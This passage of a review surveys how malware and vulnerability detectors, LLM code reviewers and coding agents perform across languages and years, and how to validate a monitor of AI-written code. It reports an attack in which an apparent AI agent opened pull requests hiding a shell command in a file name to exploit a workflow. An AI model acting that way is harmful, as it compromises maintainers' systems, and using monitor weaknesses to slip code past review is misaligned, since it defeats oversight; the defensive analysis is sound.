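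The attacks that exist only in installation commands may also have contributed. If Cerebro missed all 1,362 of them, they would account for about half of the roughly 2,645 malicious versions it missed. The set-up may have differed too. Cerebro's code isn't public, so Guo's team ran it with help from its developers, and the paper doesn't state which registry's packages Cerebro was trained on.

Deliberate evasion can't be the main cause, because 80.3% of the malicious versions didn't use it. Even if Cerebro missed every version that did, it must also have missed at least 27% of the rest.

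### Simpler malware

Several other detectors had large changes in recall between years.

| Detector | Recall by year of publication |
|---|---|
| SAP, decision tree | 87.15% in 2021, 39.49% in 2023 |
| ProfMal | 90.42% in 2021, 65.93% in 2023 |
| Cerebro | 76.61% in 2022, 27.04% in 2024–2025 |
| GENIE | Between 3.79% and 72.17%, with no steady trend |
| IntelGuard | Above 91% from 2021 onwards |
| Packj, reading the code | Above 97% in every period |

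Guo's team found that malicious packages have become less sophisticated. They averaged 12.5 calls to sensitive functions in 2021 and 6.8 in 2023. The share making only one or two such calls rose from 5.1% in 2021 to 12.6% in 2024–2025, and about half of those packages only launched a single command. The share using any evasion fell from 37.8% before 2021 to 22.1% in 2024–2025.

The team concludes that malware came to resemble ordinary code so closely that SAP's features could no longer separate the two. They call this "concept convergence". SAP partly recovered in 2024–2025, but only because attackers began using installation scripts in ways that one of its features happens to capture.

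### Is concept convergence different from concept drift?

Concept convergence, in which malware moves towards harmless code, is a kind of concept drift. Guo's team present it as an alternative to drift, the usual explanation for a detector's decline. But *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) defines concept drift as a model becoming obsolete because new data has a different distribution from the training data, and this definition does not require malware to become more complex.

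The distinction is still useful, because it affects whether retraining can help. Let p(x) be the share of malicious packages with feature values x, and q(x) the share of harmless packages with those values. For any detector that uses only these features, the highest possible value of recall minus FPR is

½ × Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

where the sum runs over all possible values of x. Suppose the only feature is whether a package contains an encoded string, and that 80% of malware and 5% of harmless packages contain one. The best possible difference is 75 points. If the malware changes so that only 20% of it contains an encoded string, the best possible difference falls to 15 points, and no amount of retraining on that feature will raise it. If malware instead changes in a way that keeps it distinct from harmless code, retraining can restore the detector.

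The npm study shows that malware became simpler, but not that this limit fell for SAP's features. To show that, the team would have to retrain SAP on recent malware and find that it still did badly, and they don't report retraining it. Their harmless packages were popular and often large, so a retrained SAP might even pick out tiny malicious packages easily by size. But it would then probably flag the many tiny harmless packages on the live registry too. For Cerebro, the team's own explanation is ordinary drift, meaning that new attack code looks unlike the code it was trained on.

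### TESSERACT's three rules

Pendlebury and colleagues set three rules for testing malware detectors realistically:

1. All training samples must be older than all test samples.
2. Within each test period, malicious and harmless samples must come from the same dates.
3. The share of malware in the test must match the share in real use.

The retest of two well-known detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, used 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. Drebin uses features such as permissions and suspicious function calls, while MaMaDroid models which functions call which. When the rules on time are followed, the final test apps are from 2015 and 2016, except in the table's first row.

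| Test | Malware in training and test | Drebin F1 | MaMaDroid F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 10% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on later apps, tested on earlier ones | 10% | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malware and harmless apps from different dates | 10% | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Realistic time order | 10% | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Realistic time order | 90% | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The last row shows why the third rule matters. MaMaDroid's F1 tripled when malware made up 90% of the data, but flagging every app in that test would give an F1 of 0.95.

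The npm benchmark breaks all three rules to some extent, but of these problems, only its share of malicious packages directly affects precision. Its harmless packages are all latest versions, while its malware dates from 2011 to 2025. The study therefore has no yearly false positive rates and can't show whether a detector that missed more malware also raised fewer false alarms.

The benchmark draws on Backstabber's Knife Collection, the archive that supplied the npm training samples for both SAP and Cerebro. Because that archive consists mostly of copies, many of the benchmark's older packages probably duplicate SAP's training samples. This would inflate the 87% for 2021 but not the 39% for 2023, since SAP's developers had finished training by late 2022. The 39% is therefore the better guide to how SAP handles new malware.

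IntelGuard's steady recall has the same weakness. Guo's team argue that retrieved precedents don't become outdated, but they don't describe limiting the store to reports older than the package under test. IntelGuard may therefore have retrieved an expert's analysis of the same attack it was classifying. A fair test would freeze the store at a date such as the end of 2021 and use only later packages. The team also credit rule updates for GuardDog's recovery to 91% after a dip, but they ran one version of GuardDog on every year, so packages from earlier years were also tested with later rules.

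### Twelve years of Android malware

The Android data covers a much longer period. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, collected just over a million apps from 2013 to 2025, except 2015. They trained four kinds of model on apps from 2013 and 2014, keeping the last month of each year for testing. The table shows results for LightGBM, a decision-tree method similar to XGBoost, averaged over the years in each period.

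| Test apps from | F1 | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | 97.5% | 98.3% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5% | 49.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2% | 35.9% | 1.3% |

The model missed far more malware but raised slightly fewer false alarms. On later code, Ievtushenko and colleagues' vulnerability detector also erred mostly by missing flaws. A team that watches only false alarms could easily fail to notice that its detector has gone out of date.

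F1 declined unevenly. It fell sharply from 2016 to 2017 and from 2023 to 2024, but was higher between 2019 and 2022 than in 2018. The dataset was meant to have equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps, but it had too little malware in 2017 and from 2023 onwards, which would lower F1 in those years even if the detector worked as well as before. This shortage doesn't explain the fall in recall. On an older Android dataset that ends in 2018, LightGBM's F1 fell from 86% to 67% and then stayed level, so the rate of decline also depends on the data.

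Tegegn and Rubin (2026) tested shorter gaps between training and test data in *The Illusion of Success*. Using Google Play apps from 2011 to 2023, they repeatedly trained six detectors on two years of apps and tested them on the next two. They kept only one version of each app and used equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps. Average recall was 80.3% in the first test year and 67.4% in the second. In the worst case, recall dropped from 74.9% to 31.1%, and in the most recent case it rose by 2 points. Accuracy on harmless apps fell by only 2.4 points on average. Tegegn and Rubin infer that most classifiers label unfamiliar apps as harmless.

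More training data did not prevent the drop, since the worst case had the largest training set. Combining detectors would not have helped much either, because they largely missed the same apps.

Tegegn and Rubin also built a deliberately naive classifier that used only the names of the code packages in each app. Its F1 was about 5% below that of Drebin, the best detector overall. A detector can therefore do well on later apps, even in a carefully time-ordered test, without recognising harmful behaviour.

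### Lucky years

A detector's apparent durability also depends on the year in which the test begins. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, trained five Android detectors on one year at a time and tested them on the next. They summarised each test with the area under time, a measure that Pendlebury's team had introduced:

AUT = 1 / (N − 1) × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2

Here f(k) is the F1 in month k, N is the number of months, and the sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. The result is close to the average monthly F1.

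| Trained on, then tested on | Drebin | MalScan |
|---|---|---|
| 2014, then 2015 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 2015, then 2016 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 2016, then 2017 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 2017, then 2018 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

MalScan, which analyses how central sensitive functions are in an app, looks better than Drebin if tested only on 2018, but it did much worse in the other three years. Chow and colleagues recommend reporting the mean and spread over several such tests. By that standard, SAP's fall between 2021 and 2023 is good evidence that a detector can fail quickly, but it doesn't show how fast detectors usually decline.

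*TESSERACT* (2024), the extended version of the 2018 study, reports that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

### When the source matters more than the date

Tests on Windows programs suggest that age is sometimes not the main problem. *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* (Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) trained detectors on two public collections, one with files from 2018 or earlier and the other with files from August 2019 to September 2020. It then tested them on other collections that describe each program with the same 2,381 features. The table shows results for the best LightGBM detector, with recall measured at the threshold that flags 0.1% of harmless programs.

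| Test collection | Dates | F1 | Recall at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out part of the training collections | Up to 2020 | 98.3% | 91.3% |
| TRITIUM | 2022 | 98.2% | 81.1% |
| SOREL-20M | 2017–2019 | 83.5% | 14.8% |

The detector did well on programs from 2022, which were newer than all its training data, but badly on SOREL-20M, which covers much the same years as that data. Something other than time must explain the poor result, such as how the SOREL-20M team chose, labelled or processed their files. Vieira and colleagues don't identify the cause.

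Adding more varied malware to the training data made this worse. Including a collection of deliberately disguised programs reduced LightGBM's F1 on SOREL-20M from 83.5% to 56.7%, and its recall at a 0.1% false positive rate to 0.2%.

The Android tests by Chow and colleagues show more clearly how an app's source can mislead a detector. When they trained Drebin on apps from Google Play, its F1 was 0.78 on other Google Play apps but 0.27 on apps from other markets. They then trained it on harmless apps from Google Play and malware from other markets. Its F1 was 0.90 on test apps with the same arrangement but 0.08 when they swapped the two sources in the test set, because Drebin had mostly learned to recognise the market. A new detector trained on the npm benchmark risks a similar problem, because the benchmark's malicious versions come from archives and mirrors and its harmless ones from npm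 itself.

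## Do large language models used as code reviewers close the gap?

Large language models narrow the gap between languages, but published results don't show that they close it. In one 2026 test, four of six general models flagged most of the C functions, whether or not they were vulnerable. AI agents that searched whole projects found fewer of the known flaws in C and C++ than in Java. For malicious code, the best results either cover only Python or aren't broken down by language.

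### The case for and against

A trained detector needs labelled malware in each language, and most languages have very little. A general language model has already been trained on code in many languages, and users can have it review a program without supplying malware examples. This seems to help. GPT-4.1 caught nearly all the malicious npm packages in PyGuard's test without any detection patterns, and all six models tested on WordPress plugins found flaws that a rule-based scanner missed.

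But a model trained on several languages isn't necessarily equally accurate in all of them. GPT-4o, for example, was clearly more accurate on Go than on Python, even after fine-tuning on both. There is also little research to go on, as *A systematic literature Review for Transformer-based Software Vulnerability detection* (2026) found only a few papers that cover several languages.

Most published tests also use models that companies have since replaced. Current models are probably better reviewers than these results suggest, but they may not have improved equally in every language.

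### Results by language from 2026 models

Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, tested six general models on 150 functions in C, Java and Python, about half of them vulnerable. A model got credit for a vulnerable function only if it also named the right type of weakness.

| Model | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Codex 5.3 | 82% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 28% |
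| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 74% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90% | 46% |

C was the worst language for false alarms. Four of the six models caught at least 95% of the vulnerable C functions, but at most 58% of the C functions they flagged were vulnerable. If half of the C functions were vulnerable, those models flagged at least two-thirds of the harmless ones. Dahiya's team think ordinary C habits, such as managing memory by hand, lead the models to flag code whether or not it has a flaw.

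The test has only about 50 functions per language, so the exact figures are uncertain. Dahiya's team also built a competing model, which had the lowest false positive rate in the test, 10%. They tried to include two newer Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos, but the models' safeguards repeatedly blocked the requests as a cybersecurity risk.

*Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (Lira, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) tested four cheaper models on real vulnerable functions, 356 in C and 77 in Python. The table shows recall when the model received only the function.

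| Model | C | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.4% | 94.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.0% | 94.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 90.5% | 89.6% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 75.6% | 72.7% |

These scores are high and differ little between languages, but the test could not measure false alarms because every function in it was vulnerable. Gemini 3 Flash, which caught nearly all the C flaws here, flagged 46% of harmless functions in Dahiya's test.

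The models' explanations are better evidence that they found real flaws. One reviewer checked 251 of Claude Haiku's explanations and judged that 243 gave the right type, location and cause. However, the models may have recognised some of these flaws from public reports. The study also can't show whether they would have invented equally convincing flaws in repaired code.

### Agents that search whole projects

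A reviewer that can search the rest of a project has a better chance of telling whether suspicious code is dangerous. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared eleven tools on C/C++ and Java in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*. Two were general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which can open files and run commands. Five were specialised detectors that use a language model for particular steps of a fixed procedure. Four were conventional analysers that rely on built-in rules.

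The team first measured how many of 265 known vulnerabilities each tool found. They then ran the tools on current versions of 24 projects or parts of projects, including sections of Linux, and estimated the false discovery rate (FDR), the share of alarms that are false.

In the table, Codex and the specialised detectors use GPT-5.4, and Claude Code uses Claude Sonnet 4.6. Recall covers only the types of weakness each tool supports. A dash means the team did not test the tool on that language.

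| Tool | Kind | C/C++ recall | C/C++ FDR | Java recall | Java FDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Agent | 60% | 9% | 64% | 32% |
| Claude Code | Agent | 59% | 74% | 82% | 82% |
| RepoAudit | Specialised | 2% | 95% | – | – |
| KNighter | Specialised | 0% | 96% | – | – |
| IRIS | Specialised | – | – | 31% | 79% |
| LLMDFA | Specialised | – | – | 3% | 100% |
| INFERROI | Specialised | – | – | 66% | 96% |
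| CodeQL | Rules | 14% | 86% | 14% | 77% |
| Semgrep | Rules | 0% | 100% | 7% | 93% |
| Clang Static Analyzer | Rules | 0% | 86% | – | – |
| SpotBugs | Rules | – | – | 15% | 86% |

The two agents were the only language-model tools that worked on both languages, and they found far more known flaws than the rule-based tools. They also raised far fewer alarms than CodeQL, which raised 6,345 on a single project. Across all 24 projects, Codex raised 44 alarms, 35 of them correct, and Claude Code raised 131, 28 of them correct.

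Codex labelled the alarms, including its own, as true or false, which could have biased the results in its favour. The team rechecked a sample by hand, taking up to five true and five false alarms per tool and project, and agreed with 94% of the labels. This sample should have included all 44 of Codex's alarms.

Detection depended heavily on how a tool used its model. RepoAudit and Codex both used GPT-5.4, but RepoAudit found 2 of the 110 known C and C++ flaws and Codex found 66. IntelGuard and SocketAI also shared a model, but their recall on npm malware differed by 49 points. A result for one reviewer is therefore weak evidence about another reviewer built on the same model.

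### Is C harder than Java?

Claude Code's recall was 23 points lower on C and C++ than on Java, and Codex's was 4 points lower. But the types of flaw also differed. Those in C and C++ all concerned memory, while most of those in Java involved unsafe handling of input.

The most similar flaws across these languages are memory leaks in C and C++ and resource leaks in Java, since in both the program fails to release something it has reserved. Codex found 68% of the memory leaks and 78% of the resource leaks, and Claude Code found 80% and 90%. With 50 flaws of each kind, chance could explain these 10-point gaps. Chance could also explain why Codex had a higher false discovery rate on Java, with 7 false alarms out of 22, than on C and C++, with 2 out of 22.

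Unfamiliar project code seems to be a bigger obstacle than the language. In one Linux file of more than 17,000 lines, both agents missed a leak because they did not identify `nlmsg_new`, a function specific to Linux, as one that reserves memory. When the team gave the tools a list of each project's functions for reserving and releasing memory, recall on memory leaks rose sharply:

| Tool | Without the list | With the list |
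|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 80% | 96% |
| Codex | 68% | 90% |
| CodeQL | 6% | 56% |
| RepoAudit | 0% | 48% |

This is encouraging for transfer to new languages, because a list of functions is much easier to supply than a set of labelled flaws. But someone still has to compile the list, and the team did not test the approach on other languages or weaknesses.

### What caused the false reports

Li, Jiang and colleagues also sorted 5,896 false alarms by cause, again using Codex and checking a sample by hand. In 63% of cases, the tool misclassified a harmless operation as dangerous. In 15%, it did not follow the data or the clean-up code into other functions. In 9%, it missed a safeguard such as an input check.

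One older set-up, IRIS with GPT-4, produced nearly a third of all these false alarms, so the overall percentages are a poor guide to the agents' errors. Claude Code's 103 false alarms were spread more evenly across causes, with 42% from misjudged operations, 19% from missing context, 18% from overlooked safeguards and 15% from following impossible paths through the program.

In one example, Claude Code wrongly reported a memory leak in Linux because a function could stop early without releasing its memory, but the function that called it released the memory. Such mistakes can occur in any language, but some depend on a language's conventions. The text editor Vim has two C/C++ functions with the same name, one for Windows and one for the operating system Haiku, and each build includes only one of them. A language model treated them as if the same program could run both.

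Whether extra context helps depends on how well the model uses it. When Lira and colleagues expanded the prompt to include the functions that each C function calls, GPT-4.1 Mini's recall fell from 76% to 51%, while Claude Haiku's stayed at 98%. An agent that chooses what to read may avoid some of this loss.

### Malicious Python packages

The evidence on malicious code is narrower. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* tested 13 models on 103 files from PyPI, 10 malicious and 93 harmless, using five prompt styles and up to three settings for the randomness of the models' answers. Averaged over these settings, F1 ranged from 0.40 for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, to 0.99 for GPT-4.1.

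Most errors were false alarms. In 51% of the combinations of model and settings, fewer than half of the flagged files were malicious, but only 1.6% of the combinations missed more than half of the malicious files. Average F1 fell from 0.74 with a plain request to 0.23 with a prompt that included worked examples, not much better than the 0.18 from flagging every file. GPT-4.1 was the exception, with a perfect score on both prompts.

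Even a perfect score on this test is weak evidence. A detector with a false positive rate of r has a (1 − r)ⁿ chance of raising no false alarms on n harmless files, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. With 93 harmless files, a detector with a false positive rate of about 3% would still have a 1 in 20 chance of a perfect result. If 1 package in 1,000 were malicious, only about 3% of that detector's alarms would be correct.

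The models were worse at explaining what made a package malicious. They missed 75% of cases of typosquatting, in which an attacker gives a package a name close to a popular one. The code doesn't show which names are popular, so the models need information about the registry, and that information differs between npm and PyPI.

### CHASE

*CHASE* (Toda and Mori, 2026) gives the model tools for finding such information. The language model Qwen3 32B plans the investigation, delegates work to two agents that use the smaller Qwen3 8B, and writes the verdict. One agent decodes hidden code, and the other searches the web, downloads files that the package refers to, and looks up addresses on VirusTotal.

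In its first run on 500 malicious and 2,500 harmless PyPI packages, CHASE caught 98.4% of the malware and raised 2 false alarms, a false positive rate of 0.08%. It timed out on the other eight malicious packages, but caught them when Toda and Mori reran it. On the same packages, MalGuard caught 92% of the malware, and GuardDog caught 85% with 206 false alarms.

If 1 package in 1,000 were malicious, about 55% of CHASE's alarms would be correct. This estimate is rough because the test produced only two false alarms. The true false alarm rate could plausibly be 0.3%, which would lower the share of correct alarms to about 25%. The harmless packages were chosen at random from new uploads, which is more realistic than using popular packages, as many tests do.

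However, the web searches may have made the malicious packages easier to identify. The packages all came from a public archive of known malware, and security companies had already reported some of the addresses they used. In Toda and Mori's main example, CHASE looked up the package's download link on VirusTotal, where seven security vendors had flagged it. A new attack might have no such record. CHASE also reads only two standard files and the code that one of them imports, so it would miss malware elsewhere in a package.

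CHASE has not been tested on npm, which Toda and Mori leave to future work. Its language models can read JavaScript, but its tools are partly specific to Python. One decrypts Fernet, a format from a Python library that appears in about 40% of malicious packages, and another runs pieces of Python code. Moving to a new language would therefore mean building and testing new tools.

### Datadog's reviewer of code changes

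Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software, has described its reviewer, BewAIre, in several engineering posts. BewAIre checks pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase), of which Datadog receives nearly 10,000 a week. Datadog also offers BewAIre to customers, so the posts contain a vendor's claims about its own product.

Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues describe the first version, from 2025, in *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*. It sent a language model the changed lines (the diff) and some details about the author and repository. Early prototypes had a false positive rate above 10%. The team say they reduced it to 0.03% over six months by improving the prompt, adding examples and excluding patterns they knew to be safe.

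Lamb's team report an accuracy above 99.3%, but it is that high mostly because most of the changes were harmless. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless changes passed, was just over 93.5%. If almost no harmless changes were flagged, recall was about 87%.

Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues, in *From single pull requests to full software packages*, describe a newer version with two stages:

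1. A cheap model reads every diff and decides whether anything looks suspicious. If not, the review ends.
2. A stronger model investigates the suspicious changes. It can read other files, check the author's history, look for changes that someone later reversed, and check the software that the new code depends on.

On 690 test diffs, the second stage raised accuracy from 97.4% to 99.86% and reduced false alarms from 17 to 0. These figures imply 18 errors before and 1 after, so one attack was missed in both cases. This is expected, because the second stage checks only the changes that the first stage flags.

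Doutre and colleagues don't give the number of malicious diffs, so readers can't calculate recall. They also don't say whether they kept the 690 diffs separate from those they used to improve the prompt. Even if nearly all 690 were harmless, finding no false alarms would be compatible with an underlying rate of about 0.4%, or 40 false alarms a week at Datadog's volume.

The same reviewer caught 95.5% of the confirmed malicious packages in Datadog's collection. Datadog scans both npm and PyPI, but its posts don't break down the results by language for either packages or pull requests. The team also found that the first stage accepted web addresses that imitated Datadog's own, a weakness unrelated to programming language, so they added a list of likely imitations.

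### An attack by an AI agent

BewAIre faced a real attack in February 2026. An account called hackerbot-claw, which described itself as an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, targeted public projects with weaknesses in their automated workflows. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026) reports that the account ran its own code on several targets and stole credentials.

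*When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, describes a pull request that an AI agent opened at Datadog on February 27. A shell command hidden in the name of a documentation file would download and run a script from the attacker's website. BewAIre identified the attack correctly. This is a good example of what general models offer, because a detector trained only on function bodies would not have examined the file name.

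BewAIre flagged the pull request 33 seconds after it opened, but the workflow had already run the command 16 seconds before the alert. That attempt failed. The agent opened a second pull request 18 minutes later, and BewAIre flagged it too, but this time the command worked and the agent added a harmless change on a separate branch. Datadog's access limits, not its reviewer, kept the agent from altering the main code, and no secrets leaked. Datadog Security Labs' newsletter *TeamPCP hitting supply chains, AI agents leveling up* credits those limits with keeping the attack "from landing", but Hamsen and colleagues state that the agent exploited one workflow.

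### What would show that the gap has closed?

A convincing test would run one reviewer, with the same model, prompt, tools and threshold, on programs in many languages. Each harmful program would have a version with the same behaviour in every language, along with similar harmless programs. The languages would need to include some that are rarer in training data than Python, JavaScript, Java and C. The programs would also have to be new, so that the model could not have memorised the answer or find it through a web search.

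The test would need to be much larger than most of those so far. Suppose recall is about 90% in two languages. To measure the difference between them to within 5 points either way, with 95% confidence, takes about 280 harmful programs in each:

n = 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × (1.96 / 0.05)² ≈ 277

A test needs about 3,000 harmless programs in each language to show that the reviewer's false positive rate is below 0.1%, even if the reviewer raises no false alarms. Recall and the false positive rate would then have to be similar across languages.

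## How should a monitor of AI-written code be validated?

Anyone validating a monitor of AI-written code should test it on code from languages, projects and time periods missing from its training data, measure its false alarms on ordinary code, and report its errors separately for each language. Published guidance supports most of these checks, and studies of code detectors have tried the rest, but none of the main studies did all of them. A monitor that passed every check on human-written malware and accidental flaws might still do worse on code that an AI model deliberately made harmful.

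### Six checks and the faults they catch

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common faults and found at least three in every paper. In 90% of the papers, the data did not fully represent the real problem. In 73%, the researchers used information they would not have had in practice, such as data from the future. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (Le, 2026) still refers researchers to this list before they design an experiment.

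Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, did the same for large language models. They checked 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 for nine faults and found at least one in each. The papers discussed only about 16% of the faults they contained.

The table combines this advice with checks from studies of code detectors. The last column gives an example of the difference each check can make, although other things also changed in some of these tests.

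| Check | Fault it catches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Remove near-copies | The detector has memorised the test samples | A random forest's recall on leaked passwords and keys fell from 86% to 56% |
| Hold out a whole language, framework or project | The detector depends on conventions it has already met | Cerebro's false positive rate on npm rose from 0.5% to 38% |
| Order the data by date | The detector has learned from the future | Drebin's F1 on Android apps fell from 0.91 to 0.58 |
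| Pair harmful code with its harmless version | The detector recognises where harm tends to occur, not the harm itself | Qwen3-8B's false positive rate rose from 23% to 94% |
| Sample ordinary harmless code | The harmless test samples are unusually easy | The false positive rate of Ladisa and colleagues' joint model on npm rose from 0.2% to 9.3% |
| Report recall and FPR for each language at one fixed threshold | An average hides a language on which the detector fails | MulVuln flagged 51% of harmless JavaScript functions but 90% of harmless C functions |

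To prevent leakage, Arp and colleagues recommend separating the test data when it is first collected and not using it until the final evaluation. Researchers often break this rule by accident, for instance by calculating word weights over the whole dataset before they split it. Evertz and colleagues measured the effect of leakage by adding test functions to the training data of CodeT5+, a small code model. Leaking 20% of the test set raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11, and larger leaks raised it further, almost in proportion to their size.

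Evaluators can't remove copies of test code from a commercial model's pretraining data, so Evertz and colleagues recommend using test data from after the model's training cut-off. For older data, they suggest giving the model half of a known function and asking for the rest. They tried this with seven models on 100 functions and 100 commit messages from PrimeVul, and no model reproduced any of them. This is some evidence that the models hadn't memorized PrimeVul, but a model that can't reproduce a function may still have memorized a security advisory about it.

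Harmful and harmless samples should come from the same source where possible. Arp and colleagues trained and tested Drebin on harmless apps from Google Play and malware from Chinese app stores, and it caught 96% of the malware. When they took the malware from Google Play too, it caught 85%. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because most of the apps were harmless. Drebin had partly learned to recognise the store, as in Chow and colleagues' Android tests. One of its five strongest signs of a harmless app was the address play.google.com.

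Paired tests, such as PrimeVul's, need ordinary harmless code alongside them. A pair shows whether the detector responds to the harmful part, but pairs can't show how many false alarms to expect, because most code in use isn't a repaired version of something harmful. Malicious packages seldom have a harmless counterpart, though the 12 altered copies of legitimate PyPI packages in Ladisa and colleagues' trial do.

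The exact version of the language model behind a monitor also matters. Evertz and colleagues gave the same hate-speech task to two versions of GPT-4. One caught 82% of the hateful posts and the other caught 41%. A test of one version is therefore weak evidence about the next, even if the provider sells both under the same name.

### What can a test with no false alarms prove?

GPT-4.1's perfect score on 93 harmless PyPI files was compatible with a true false positive rate of about 3%. A similar bound applies to any test with no false alarms. For n independent harmless samples, the 95% upper bound is the rate r at which the chance of no false alarms, (1 − r)ⁿ, falls to 5%:

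(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When r is small, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so r ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Doutre and colleagues reported no false alarms on 690 test changes, and the bound of about 0.4% on the false-alarm rate is 3/690. That calculation treats all 690 changes as harmless, but some were malicious, so the real bound is higher. If a tenth were malicious, the bound would be 3/621, or 0.48%, which is at most about 48 false alarms in a week with 10,000 changes.

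The false positive rate of 0.03% cited earlier can't have come only from Lamb and colleagues' test set, although they list it among the results on that set. The set held hundreds of changes, and even one false alarm among 999 harmless changes would be a rate of 0.1%. The figure more likely comes from the months when BewAIre ran on live code and security staff checked every alarm. Supporting a rate of 0.03% takes about 10,000 harmless changes with no false alarms, and Datadog receives that many harmless changes in roughly a week.

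For a language with only 50 harmless test samples, the bound is 3/50, or 6%, so a monitor that raises no false alarms on them could still have a false positive rate of 6%. At that rate, if 1 program in 1,000 were harmful and the monitor caught 90% of harmful programs, only about 1 alarm in 68 would be correct.

The same reasoning applies to missed attacks. GPT-4.1 caught all 10 malicious files in the same PyPI test. The approximation is poor for so few samples, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 26% on the share of malicious files GPT-4.1 would miss.

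The bound is too optimistic if the samples aren't independent, because ten near-copies of a function provide little more evidence than one. It is also too optimistic when a test covers several languages. Each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so with eight languages the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 34%. For 95% confidence in all eight bounds at once, the 3 in the formula has to rise to about 5. Showing a false positive rate below 0.1% would then take about 5,000 harmless samples in each language, or 40,000 in total.

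### Setting the threshold for the people who read the alarms

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on who has to check them. In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) tuned one detector of malicious Python packages for two kinds of user. The volunteers who maintain PyPI have about 20 minutes a week for this work. They tried malware scanning in 2020 but stopped two years later because of false alarms. A company's security team checks far fewer packages, so it can accept a higher false positive rate to catch more malware.

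The team started from Ladisa and colleagues' open-source detector and added features, including counts of 215 sensitive Python functions. They also trained it on disguised copies of known malware to make it more robust. They then ran it for 37 days on about 92,000 new PyPI releases, of which 216 were malicious, and on 1,596 releases of packages that a multinational company uses.

| Target FPR | Recall on PyPI | Precision on PyPI | False alarms a day, PyPI | False alarms a day, company |
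|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 96.3% | 0.75% | 743 | 3.5 |
| 10% | 90.7% | 2.1% | 247 | 1.2 |
| 1% | 83.3% | 18.7% | 21 | 0.05 |
| 0.1% | 42.6% | 53.2% | 2.2 | 0 |
| 0.05% | 35.6% | 68.8% | 0.9 | – |

Montaruli and colleagues recommend the 0.1% setting for PyPI and the 10% setting for the company. No attack hit the company's packages during the trial, so the detector's recall there is unknown.

The paper's estimate that PyPI's volunteers would need about 15 minutes a week at the 0.1% setting counts only false alarms, at a minute each. But the volunteers would have to check every alarm to find out which were false. There were about 33 alarms a week in total, which would take 33 minutes and exceed the time budget. The 0.05% setting would take about 21 minutes and catch 36% of the malware instead of 43%.

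The trial also shows that a false positive rate doesn't carry over from one collection of code to another. The threshold that flagged 10% of harmless packages on PyPI flagged only 2.9% of the company's, probably because companies mostly use established packages, while many new uploads to PyPI are small or unfinished. A threshold set on Python could likewise produce a higher or lower false positive rate on Go or Rust.

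Arp and colleagues advise choosing the threshold on separate validation data, because choosing it on the test data makes the detector look better than it is. Montaruli's team probably chose it on the test data in some of their tests. In an earlier 80-day trial, eleven versions of the detector all had false positive rates between 0.99% and 1.00% against a target of 1%. Thresholds chosen beforehand would be unlikely to come so close every time. Choosing thresholds on the test data is a fair way to compare versions, but in real use the threshold has to be set before the code to be checked has arrived and been labelled.

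Even with that help, recall at a 1% false positive rate fell from about 95% in the laboratory to 69% in the 80-day trial. Adding packages from that trial to the training data raised recall in the later, 37-day trial from 71% to 83%. Live code can therefore be used to improve a detector as well as to test it, as long as the final test uses code that arrived after the code used for training.

### Which checks did the main studies meet?

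In the table, "Live" means a study met the check only in a trial on newly arriving code. "Partly" means it met a weaker form of the check, such as removing only exact copies, or reporting some scores for each language but not both recall and the false positive rate. A dash means there is no clear evidence that the study met the check.

| Study | Near-copies removed | Held out | Ordered by date | Harmless versions paired | Ordinary harmless code | Both rates by language |
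|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladisa and colleagues | Yes | – | Live | – | Live | Partly |
| Zhang, Huang and colleagues (Cerebro) | – | Language | Live | – | Live | Partly |
| Lopatkin and colleagues (MOLOT) | Partly | Language | Live | – | Live | Partly |
| Guo, Liu and colleagues (npm) | Partly | – | Partly | – | – | – |
| Montaruli and colleagues | – | – | Live | – | Live | – |
| Ding and colleagues (PrimeVul) | Partly | – | Yes | Yes | Partly | – |
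| Shu and colleagues | Partly | – | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Ievtushenko and colleagues | Partly | Project | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| *Verify Before You Fix* | – | Language | – | – | – | Partly |
| *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics* | – | Language | – | – | – | Yes |
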